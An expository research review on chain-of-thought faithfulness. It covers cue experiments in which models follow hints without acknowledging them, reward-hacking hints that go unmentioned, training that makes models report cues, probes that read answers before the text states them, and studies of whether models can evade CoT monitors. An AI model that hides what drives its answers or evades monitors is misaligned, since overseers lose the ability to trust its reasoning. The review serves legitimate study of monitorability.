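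Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added cues to prompts for hard reasoning tasks, such as a positional pattern in the worked examples' answers or an answer attributed to an authority. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues systematically influenced the answers but were never mentioned in the chains. Hase and Potts, in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), describe the same chains as selective readings of the evidence in the prompt, made to reach conclusions that seemed predetermined.

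Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of cue. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the relevant cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for a higher reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

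### Twelve open models

Young repeated the test with twelve open-weight reasoning models. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The cues always pointed to a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the chain as depending on the cue in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where the model switched its answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

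Young also used a second method, in which a program searched each chain for phrases such as "professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgment. A panel of three language models judged only the chains without a match. The two methods gave quite different results:

| Cue | Switched cases | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
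| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A sixth cue, which moved the wrong answer to position A, produced only 186 switches, and Young left it out of this comparison.

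Young concludes that models are least likely to acknowledge social pressure, meaning the first two cues. But by the second method, models acknowledged the professor more often than any other cue. This is probably because a chain of thought can mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds, which only the second method counts as an acknowledgment.

Some models' ranks changed considerably between the two methods, although the paper describes the ranking as stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh under the Claude judge and first under the other method, while OLMo-3.1-32B fell from third to ninth.

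Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, uses the same data to argue that a faithfulness rate is not an objective property of a model. For the professor cue, two of the measurement methods agreed barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The results for DeepSeek-R1 have the same problem. Its rate was 74.8% in *Lie to Me* and 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the newer study's cues were more explicit, that its judge used a broader definition, and that the model may have changed in the meantime, so the two figures don't show that R1 became more likely to mention what influenced its answers. Comparisons within *Lie to Me* are safer, and there the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models scored higher than their predecessors by both methods.

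Young also searched the reasoning and the final reply separately for keywords referring to the cues. These appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select exactly one answer, and a short reply with no explanation would also leave out the cue. In either case, someone who sees only the reply will miss most of the acknowledgments.

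These rates may not apply to helpful hints. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Hints in ordinary prompts are usually meant to help, so a test with only harmful hints could overstate how often models acknowledge hints in normal use.

### When the answer selects the argument

When a model follows a hint, its chain of thought usually contains an argument for the hinted answer. A reader who wants the correct answer has to decide how much weight to give that argument.

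Suppose B and C are equally likely, and an unbiased writer would produce a convincing argument for B 80% of the time if B is right and 20% of the time if B is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the argument should raise the reader's belief in B from 50% to 80%. Now suppose a cue has already swayed the model towards B, and the model would write such an argument 90% of the time whether or not B is right. The likelihood ratio is then 90/90 = 1, so the reader's belief should stay at 50%, even if the argument is word for word the same.

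Every sentence in such a chain can be true, so checking them one by one may turn up nothing wrong. Suppose there are eight sound and independent considerations, four for B and four for C, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for its side, so that together they cancel out. Starting from even odds, a chain that lists all four for B and only one for C gives odds of 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 for B, or a belief of 77%. The steps support B, but they are not the basis for the answer, because the model chose them to fit an answer that came from the cue.

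The cue may itself be evidence for a reader who knows about it. If a professor who is right 80% of the time on such questions suggests B, the reader would be justified in giving B a probability of 0.8, but the model's argument would not change that probability.

Usually the reader doesn't know whether a cue affected the chain. Suppose that a cue sways the model towards B 30% of the time, regardless of whether B is right, and that the model otherwise behaves like the unbiased writer. Let *r* be the share of swayed chains that acknowledge the cue. For a chain that argues for B and mentions no cue, the likelihood ratio is

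[ 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3(1 − r) × 0.9 ] / [ 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3(1 − r) × 0.9 ]

| Swayed chains that acknowledge the cue | Likelihood ratio of a silent chain | Belief in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 2.2 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 2.9 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 3.5 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 0.80 |

The three middle rows are close to the measured rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for Young's twelve models together and for the best of those twelve. In this example, when a model acknowledges cues more often, its chains that mention no cue are more trustworthy, because fewer of them leave out a cue that swayed the answer. Even if the model never acknowledges a cue, its arguments keep some value, since most of them don't come from one.

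The discussion above concerns the correct answer, Y. A chain of thought swayed by a hint is an excellent guide to the model's own answer, A, because nearly everything in it points to that answer.

### Training models to report the cue

Hase and Potts developed a training method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, to make models report what influenced them. It rewards a chain if another model can use it to predict what the first model would answer to a different version of the question. With cues, it works as follows:

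- The model answers a question with a cue and the same question without it.
- A second model, the monitor, reads both questions and the model's chain and answer for the version with the cue. It then predicts the answer to the version without the cue.
- If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain to state the influence of the cue. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a chain from which the monitor predicts correctly.
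- Training makes chains that lead to correct predictions more likely and the others less likely.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called it a minor matter and agreed with her. After training, the model wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would call this wrong, but would adjust its response to match her opinion. It then gave the same answer as before. The method doesn't discourage deference, but it lets the reader see what the model would have concluded without the cue and discount the final answer.

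On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the share of cue-driven answers that the monitor detected from 12% to 87%. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the model did not achieve this by blaming the cue every time. Asking for a faithful chain worked less well. On MMLU, a large Qwen3 model scored 25 points higher with training than with the best prompt, on a measure that combines detections and false alarms. The improvement also carried over to kinds of cue that were absent from training. Accuracy on the tasks usually fell by one or two points.

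The combined score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. One cue against an option was a comment saying that it was incorrect and that the language model shouldn't see this.

Hase and Potts also trained models on more general changes to the question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. The monitor's predictions improved by only about two points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the answers became more predictable, not because the chains became more informative. Training on cues didn't help with these general changes, nor did training on general changes help with cues. The models seem to have learned to report a particular kind of influence, and there is little evidence yet that they became better at reporting what influences their answers in general.

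### Whether silence makes an account false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the test confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. Any short explanation of a large computation has to leave things out. A chain of thought might describe real reasoning but omit the hint that prompted it.

They first reproduced the usual result with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. At least 80% of the switched chains didn't mention the cue. They then took the chains that didn't mention it and replaced them with three dots, leaving the cue in the prompt. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%, so those chains had been affecting the answer.

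To separate the effect of the chain from the direct effect of the cue, they used mediation analysis. Let *x* be the question, *x*ₕ the question with the cue, *c* the chain the model writes for *x*, and *c*ₕ the chain it writes for *x*ₕ. If *p* is the probability of the cued answer, then

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose the cued answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither the cue nor the cued chain, 0.35 with only the cue, and 0.40 with only the cued chain. The cue's direct effect is then 0.25, and its indirect effect, through the chain, is 0.30. For the professor cue, the indirect effect differed clearly from zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions, although the chains didn't mention the professor.

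These chains therefore influenced the answer, but some of the indirect effect may come from the model copying an answer stated at the end of the chain. The result also doesn't make the chains a better guide to the correct answer. If a cue leads the model to write a one-sided argument that raises the probability of the cued answer, the indirect effect is large, but the chain still misleads the reader.

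Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. They sampled many chains for each question and computed the probability that at least one of *k* switched chains mentioned the cue. For the professor cue, this probability reached nearly 90% at *k* = 16 in one model and stayed below 50% in the other two. For cues in metadata or in a visual pattern, it hardly rose with *k* in the small models. They take the rise as a sign of incomplete reporting, and the difference between cues as evidence that the mentions aren't just lucky samples.

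But the probability that at least one of *k* chains mentions the cue can't fall as *k* grows, and occasional mentions would produce both patterns. If each chain independently mentions the cue 13% of the time, at least one of 16 will mention it 89% of the time. With a rate of 0.2% per chain, that drops to 3%. A reader normally sees only one chain, so a mention in one of the other fifteen doesn't help.

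The measure is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge. In a check against human labels, only 36% of the chains that the judge marked as mentioning the cue actually mentioned it, and the judge marked only 31% of all the chains that mentioned it. The researchers repeated the test with dots on chains that contained no words from the cue, and their conclusions held. They don't report a similar check for the measure with *k* chains.

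### Cues that may be too weak to mention

A switch shows that the cue changed the answer, but not how large its effect was. A cue that raises the probability of B from 45% to 55% multiplies the odds by only about 1.5, yet a model that always gives its most likely answer will switch to B. A cue that raises B from 2% to 98% multiplies the odds by 2,401 and also counts as one switch. In the first case, a chain that discusses the question but omits the cue leaves out a minor influence, although the answer would have been different without the cue.

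Young's results partly fit this explanation. The Claude judge found the fewest acknowledgments for the claim about an earlier conversation, which switched about 11% of the answers, and the most for the stolen answer key, which switched about 54%. But the second method gives a different order, and the cue about the stolen key also included an instruction to use the information, which makes a mention more likely. Sampling many answers with and without each cue would measure its strength better.

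Repeated answers would also help identify switches that the cue didn't cause. Young ran each prompt once, and models served over the internet may answer the same prompt differently even at a temperature of zero. If a model was about equally likely to answer B or C, it might have switched without the cue, and then there would be no influence for it to report. This matters most for weak cues, where random switches make up a larger share of the total.

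METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, questions whether a chain should be expected to report everything. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treats the chain as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as a narrative of the model's reasoning. On this view, a model needs no scratchpad to copy an answer from the prompt, so the copying may leave no trace in the chain. METR's experiments suggest that chains may still contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

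### Tasks that need written steps

If a model can't use a cue without working something out in writing, its chain of thought should reveal the cue. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues tested this in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), using simple cues that stated the answer outright and complex cues that required a calculation to find it. For example, a prompt might give the answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, and 26 mod 4 is 2, which stands for C.

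*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) reports that the Gemini models in the original study often followed simple cues without mentioning them. They chose the answer hidden in a complex cue hardly more often than they would have without the cue. When they did follow a complex cue, they worked it out openly in their chain of thought.

Dhoot repeated the experiment with eleven models from six families, using questions that each model could usually answer. With simple cues, the rate at which models followed the cue without mentioning it was above the baseline in every model, by 3 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and 38 points in GPT-5.5. With complex cues, the largest increase was 5 points. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't specific to Gemini.

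The reason for the pattern is less clear. Dhoot notes that the models may have been unable to decode the complex cues, or may have been less inclined to follow them. Inability seems unlikely, because nearly all the models could decode such cues almost perfectly when allowed to write a chain of thought. Perhaps they didn't do the calculation because they could answer the question directly.

A second experiment measured how much each model needed its chain by comparing how accurately it decoded a cue with a chain and without one. Most models needed a chain for cues such as (4657 × 3286) mod 4, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Longer numbers made little difference, perhaps because the remainder after division by 4 depends only on the last two digits. The models may therefore have used a shortcut instead of multiplying large numbers without a chain.

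Even when a model could decode the cue silently, it usually wrote out the calculation. For every combination of model and task, at most 30% of the cues the model followed went unmentioned. Nobody had asked the models to hide anything, and Dhoot warns that training against a monitor could make them stop writing out the calculation. A model might also write its working in a form that a monitor can't understand, which these experiments didn't test.

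Models also need a chain for fewer tasks than before. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model with this ability could probably decode a cue like (X + D) mod 4 without writing anything, and a monitor would then learn of the cue only if the model mentioned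 it.

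## Answers that can be read from a model before it states them

A model's answer may be settled many lines before its text reveals it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases without adding cues to the question or editing the reasoning steps. It calls a chain of thought "performative" if the text continues as though the answer were still undecided when the model's internal activations already strongly indicate one answer.

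The experiments used two models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps of reasoning.

### Three readings of the same chain

At each point in a chain, the researchers predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

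- An attention probe takes in the activations from all the tokens so far, learns which tokens to weight most, and gives a probability for each option.
- A forced answer gives the model's own probability for each of the four letters if it has to answer at once.
- A monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and names the option the model seems to be heading for, or replies "N/A" if there is no clear sign.

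All three readings are about the model's own answer, A. Averaged over all positions in R1's MMLU chains, the attention probe predicted A correctly 88.0% of the time, while a simpler probe that used only one token's activations did so 31.9% of the time, not much better than guessing. Information about the answer seems to be concentrated at certain tokens, so a probe that uses one arbitrary token usually misses it.

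On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning of the chain, but the monitor took much longer to reach similar accuracy. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B over 90% before the first step. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. On GPQA, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

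The monitor was instructed not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. A reader who was free to use the question and knew the right answer could often have predicted R1's answer before the first step. The gap on MMLU therefore shows only that the answer appeared late in the text, not that R1 concealed it. But the monitor had the same instructions on GPQA, so the instructions don't explain why the two sets of questions gave such different results.

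### The performativity rate

Boppana and colleagues measured the gap by fitting a smooth curve to each reading's accuracy over the course of the chain. The performativity rate is the average difference in slope between the probe's curve (or the forced answer's) and the monitor's.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
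| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The average slope over a whole chain is the total rise in accuracy, so the rate is roughly how much the probe's lead over the monitor shrinks. If the probe's accuracy goes from 80% to 95% and the monitor's from 35% to 95%, the rises are 0.15 and 0.60, and the rate is 0.45, which is also the probe's lead at the start. By this reading, the probe's lead shrank by about 42 percentage points in R1's MMLU chains and by about 1 point in its GPQA chains.

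The rate can be near zero even when the probe is ahead of the monitor. It would also have been zero if the monitor had stayed 45 points behind the probe throughout. On GPQA, the probe and the forced answer were somewhat ahead of the monitor. At the start of R1's chains, at least one of the two was already right about 60% of the time, compared with 44% for two independent guesses.

The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and used them unchanged on GPQA, where they were less accurate. A weak probe would understate how available the early answer was. But the forced answers need no training and give nearly the same rates for R1.

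### Larger models and easier questions

Boppana and colleagues also compared R1 with four smaller models distilled from it, using MMLU questions. The answer was generally readable earlier in larger models. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the chain. The monitor lagged less for the smaller models, especially early on.

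This is probably because a large model knows more facts, so it can answer from memory questions that a small model has to work out. However, the evidence for a steady effect of size is limited. The models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results, and many of the probes for the larger two failed, possibly because their training was unstable. The original R1 differs from the other four in training as well as size.

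Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found a similar pattern across tasks. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions, and read the activations at the last token before the chain began. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging the published figures over the five models gives this table:

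| Task | Probe's score before the chain | Accuracy gained from the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Judging claims about sport | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

Where the chain did not improve accuracy, the final answer could be read almost perfectly in advance. On logical deduction, the model evidently did much of the work of reaching its answer during the chain. On the sports questions, the answer was mostly readable in advance, but the chain still raised accuracy by over nine points. Both results are possible because an answer can be predictable in most cases and still depend on the reasoning in the rest.

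### Backtracking and doubt

If R1 wrote "wait" or "let me reconsider" just as often when its answer was settled as when it wasn't, these phrases would be for show. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step that backtracked, reported a sudden realisation or reconsidered earlier reasoning. They then separated out the 215 of R1's 522 MMLU chains in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

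Chains in which the probe was more sure had 0.020 expressions of doubt per step, and the others had 0.045. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. Expressions of doubt were therefore about twice as common when the probe was less sure, which is good evidence that they carry some information about the model's state.

The figures don't support the abstract's stronger claim that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in chains with large shifts in the probe's reading. Given R1's overall rate of 0.038 per step, roughly 15% of the moments came from chains in which the probe was confident throughout. The remaining chains may not all contain a large shift either, since that group would also include a chain in which the probe stayed around 70%.

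The researchers also tested whether expressions of doubt come shortly before or after a shift in the probe's reading. In R1's MMLU chains, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a shift as at other times. They found no such pattern on GPQA, and in gpt-oss-120b the doubt tended to come before the shift. The results also changed with the number of steps counted around a shift, so they don't establish whether the text follows the internal change or causes it.

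### Stopping when the probe is confident

A program can use the probe to end a chain early, stopping as soon as the probe's confidence in one option passes a chosen threshold and taking that option as the answer. Boppana and colleagues report that this saves up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, at similar accuracy. Stopping R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens, and stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA saved half. Each kept 97% of the original accuracy, so a model that had been right on 90 questions out of 100 would now be right on about 87.

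The three lost answers are relevant to whether the skipped reasoning affected the answer. In another of R1's MMLU chains, the task was to predict the output of a print statement in Python 3. The probe's confidence in option B, which follows the rules of Python 2, rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 considered the differences between the versions, and both the text and the probe moved to another answer. A program that stopped the chain at 90% would have returned option B, which R1 later rejected.

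### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to find when an answer becomes stable. They forced an answer after every sentence of each chain and recorded the probability of the model's preferred answer. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA. They kept only chains that made a clear difference, meaning that the model was wrong without the chain and that the chain raised its confidence by at least 0.5.

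The commitment boundary is the sentence at which confidence rises most. Every chain has such a sentence, but in 3,119 chains from gpt-oss-20b on the MATH-500 problems, the rise there was a median of 4.6 times the second-largest rise. After the boundary, the forced answer nearly always matched the final one, and confidence stayed above the midpoint between its values with no chain and with the full chain.

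The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma reached it after 13% to 23% of the tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues contrast this with *Reasoning Theater*, which emphasizes difficulty. But the two results are compatible, because Scalena and colleagues had removed every question that a model could answer without a chain of thought, and the answers to those questions should be readable from the start.

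Before the boundary, the models often held a different answer for a while. These temporary answers had an average probability of 0.69 in gpt-oss-20b's mathematics chains, and chains that contained them were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. When the researchers sampled several chains for the same problem, the temporary answers were mostly the same.

They call the steps after the boundary "epiphenomenal", a term from philosophy for something that accompanies a process without affecting it. To test this, they shifted a share of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains up or down by at most 5 and forced a new answer. In one condition, they kept the whole chain and changed only numbers after the boundary. In the other, they cut the chain at the boundary and changed numbers before it.

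| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes after the boundary | Same answer, changes before it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

The steps before the boundary clearly matter more, but the later steps also have some effect, since changing their numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs in the 50% condition. The comparison is also uneven, because the model could still read an intact derivation when the later numbers were changed but had no other derivation to use when the earlier ones were changed.

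A selection effect also makes the later steps seem to have no influence. Suppose that a model reaches 30 cm, checks it, finds a mistake and changes to 32 cm. Then 30 cm counts as a temporary answer, and the boundary usually falls later, where 32 cm replaces it. If the check finds no mistake, 30 cm is the final answer and the check falls after the boundary. The steps after the boundary are therefore mostly checks that the answer passed, which don't show whether a failed check would have changed it. Scalena and colleagues, who measured only the effect on a forced answer, warn against concluding that these steps are useless.

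They also trained probes to detect the boundary from activations. On MATH-500, stopping at the first detection saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the original accuracy. Waiting for five detections in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy.

### Models in which probes found nothing

Earlier attempts to read a model's answer in advance had mostly failed. In a project published on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Sosis tested five Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on elementary mathematics questions with three answer options. None of the models got half the questions right without a chain of thought, but all except the smallest got more than three-quarters right with one.

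Sosis compared rollouts, forced answers and probes after each sentence. On questions that the original chain got right, nearly all the rollouts also reached the right answer, even from the beginning, again except in the smallest model. Forced answers were hardly more accurate 60% to 80% of the way through the chain than at the start. The probes barely beat chance until the chain had computed the answer's value in writing.

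The rollouts were probably so consistent because each one did the calculation in writing, not because the model had the answer in advance. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues used a different method in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* and also concluded that models work out multi-step arithmetic during the chain of thought.

The type of question probably explains much of the contrast with R1 on MMLU, since a model can't recall the result of a new calculation. The type of probe may also contribute. Sosis's probes read one token at a time, like the simple probe that failed on R1. On everyday reasoning questions, they couldn't predict the answer even at the end of the chain, when the model was about to give it. The information must have been available to the model by then, so the probes failed to detect it.

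*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* reports a similar failure in the much larger Gemma-3 27B, on harder two-option questions. In chains of about 260 tokens, the accuracy of probes that read a single token stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens and reached the model's own accuracy only in the last 10. The post proposes trying an attention probe, the type that later worked on R1.

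In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out which parts of a chain affect the answer to a logical problem and which only sound plausible. They cut the chain short and asked the model how confident it was. This method needs no probe, but it depends on the reported confidence being accurate, and a model that detected the test could give a misleading figure.

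### A strong prior or a settled decision

Suppose a probe assigns 95% probability to option B at the start of a chain, and the model ends by choosing B. The answer may already have been fixed, so that nothing the model wrote could have changed it. Or the model may have started with a strong prior for B that the steps then confirmed, in which case it used the reasoning even though the answer stayed the same.

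In the second case, suppose the model checks B, and the check supports B 99% of the time if B is right and 20% of the time if B is wrong. With a prior of 95%, Bayes' rule gives two outcomes:

- The check supports B in 95% of chains, and confidence rises from 95% to 99%.
- The check goes against B in 5% of chains, and confidence falls to 19%, so the model changes its answer.

In 19 chains out of 20, this model's readings are nearly the same as those of a model whose answer is fixed before it writes the check. Averaging over all the chains doesn't distinguish the two, because the average confidence is 95% both before and after the check, as the martingale property requires. The two models differ only in how they respond to a finding against B.

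If a calibrated probe gives an option 95%, the model will choose a different one about 5% of the time. In those cases, the reasoning may have overturned a prior, or the model may have decided on another option from the start and the probe misread it. Good calibration doesn't distinguish between these explanations. On a single question, rollouts could help to tell them apart, because they should all end with the same answer if the model has already decided.

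The Python chain is a naturally occurring example of an overturned prior. Boppana and colleagues didn't introduce contrary findings into the chains where the probe was confident throughout, so we can't tell from their results how many of those chains reflect a settled decision.

Cox and colleagues did run a test of this kind, on questions that the models had originally answered correctly. When they replaced the chain with three dots, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they supplied a chain with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, the results depended on the task. On anachronisms, the probe was almost perfect and the chain was hardly needed, so by either measure the answers were already settled before the chain. The mistaken chain still changed more than half of them in every model.

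Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found the same with addition. Versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 from two training stages could do nearly all of the sums without any working. For ten of these sums, Dalton gave both versions a complete chain, written by the earlier version, that led to a wrong total. The earlier version then gave the wrong total all ten times, and the later version seven times.

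These experiments are evidence against inferring that a model has already decided on an answer because the answer can be read from it early, but they have limits. A supplied chain may state the wrong conclusion, and the model may just copy it. The models were also all fairly small, unlike large reasoning models such as R1. As the experiments with altered steps showed, reasoning models often notice a planted error and correct it, so an unchanged answer wouldn't prove that they had decided in advance. A better test would give a confident model a contrary finding that is *true*, like the one about Python 3, since a good reasoner should accept it.

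A model's strong prior can also influence which findings appear in its reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) argues that a model's initial belief affects both the reasoning it writes and how it uses that reasoning to reach an answer. A model might rarely produce evidence against its initial belief, even if it responds correctly to such evidence when it appears.

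Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, may have found a few cases in which reasoning overcame a wrong first inclination. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10. Jo then used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, on six of the runs that ended in "drive". In five of them, the oracle's reading just before the recommendation was "walk".

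Jo suggests that walking was the default and that long reasoning sometimes overrode it. But the reading came after that reasoning, when the model was about to write "drive", so an accurate oracle should have detected the change. The oracle's accuracy also depended heavily on wording. In 16 runs that ended in "walk", it correctly read the answer as the model was writing it 11 times when the question offered "walk or drive", but only twice when the question was open. The result is only suggestive because it rests on six runs and an unreliable oracle.

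### Information that is present but may be unused

A probe can extract the answer from the activations even if the model doesn't use the same information to choose it. R1 usually answers MMLU questions correctly, so a probe that detected which option best fits the question would predict R1's choice well, even if R1 hadn't yet made one. Chains that end in a wrong answer would be more informative, because the correct option differs from R1's choice.

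Researchers have to change the information to find out whether a model uses it. Cox and colleagues steered models by adding the probe's direction to their activations while they wrote the chain. This often flipped the answer, and in some cases the chain changed to support the new answer. When steered towards "yes" on a sports question, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and based its conclusion on that. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the answer didn't follow from them.

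The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have partly influenced the choice of word at the end rather than an early decision. Steering also had little success in the one reasoning model tested.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a different decision, whether to call an outside tool such as a search engine. A probe could predict this decision with high confidence before the chain began, in some cases before the first token. Steering reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the chain then often contained reasons for the new decision rather than objections to it.

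Researchers can also remove the information from the activations. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), erasing the direction for the answer token changed whether the answer was right in up to 55% of cases. Such figures need to be compared with the effect of random changes of the same size, because in the steering experiments by Cox and colleagues, random directions flipped up to about half of the answers at high strengths, as guessing between two options would.

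Steering can also fail completely. Dalton trained probes to detect the carries in addition, the 1s that pass from one column to the next. The probes were more accurate than always guessing the more common value (about 72% against 57% for incoming carries, at the end of the prompt). But moving the activations along the probe's direction didn't make the model more likely to give the total that the changed carry implied. The model may store carries in a more complicated form, or the probe may have found a by-product of the calculation.

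Dalton's forced answers support the same conclusion. The model could often give the correct total immediately after the prompt, but its accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. Halfway through, at most 19% of the chains had reached a correct answer that stayed correct at every later point. The drop shows that an answer can be available at the start without being settled. It doesn't mean that the model had lost the answer, because an interruption may push it to repeat a partial result instead of the total. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that reason in internal vectors instead of words, where the right answer can become readable before later steps stabilise it.
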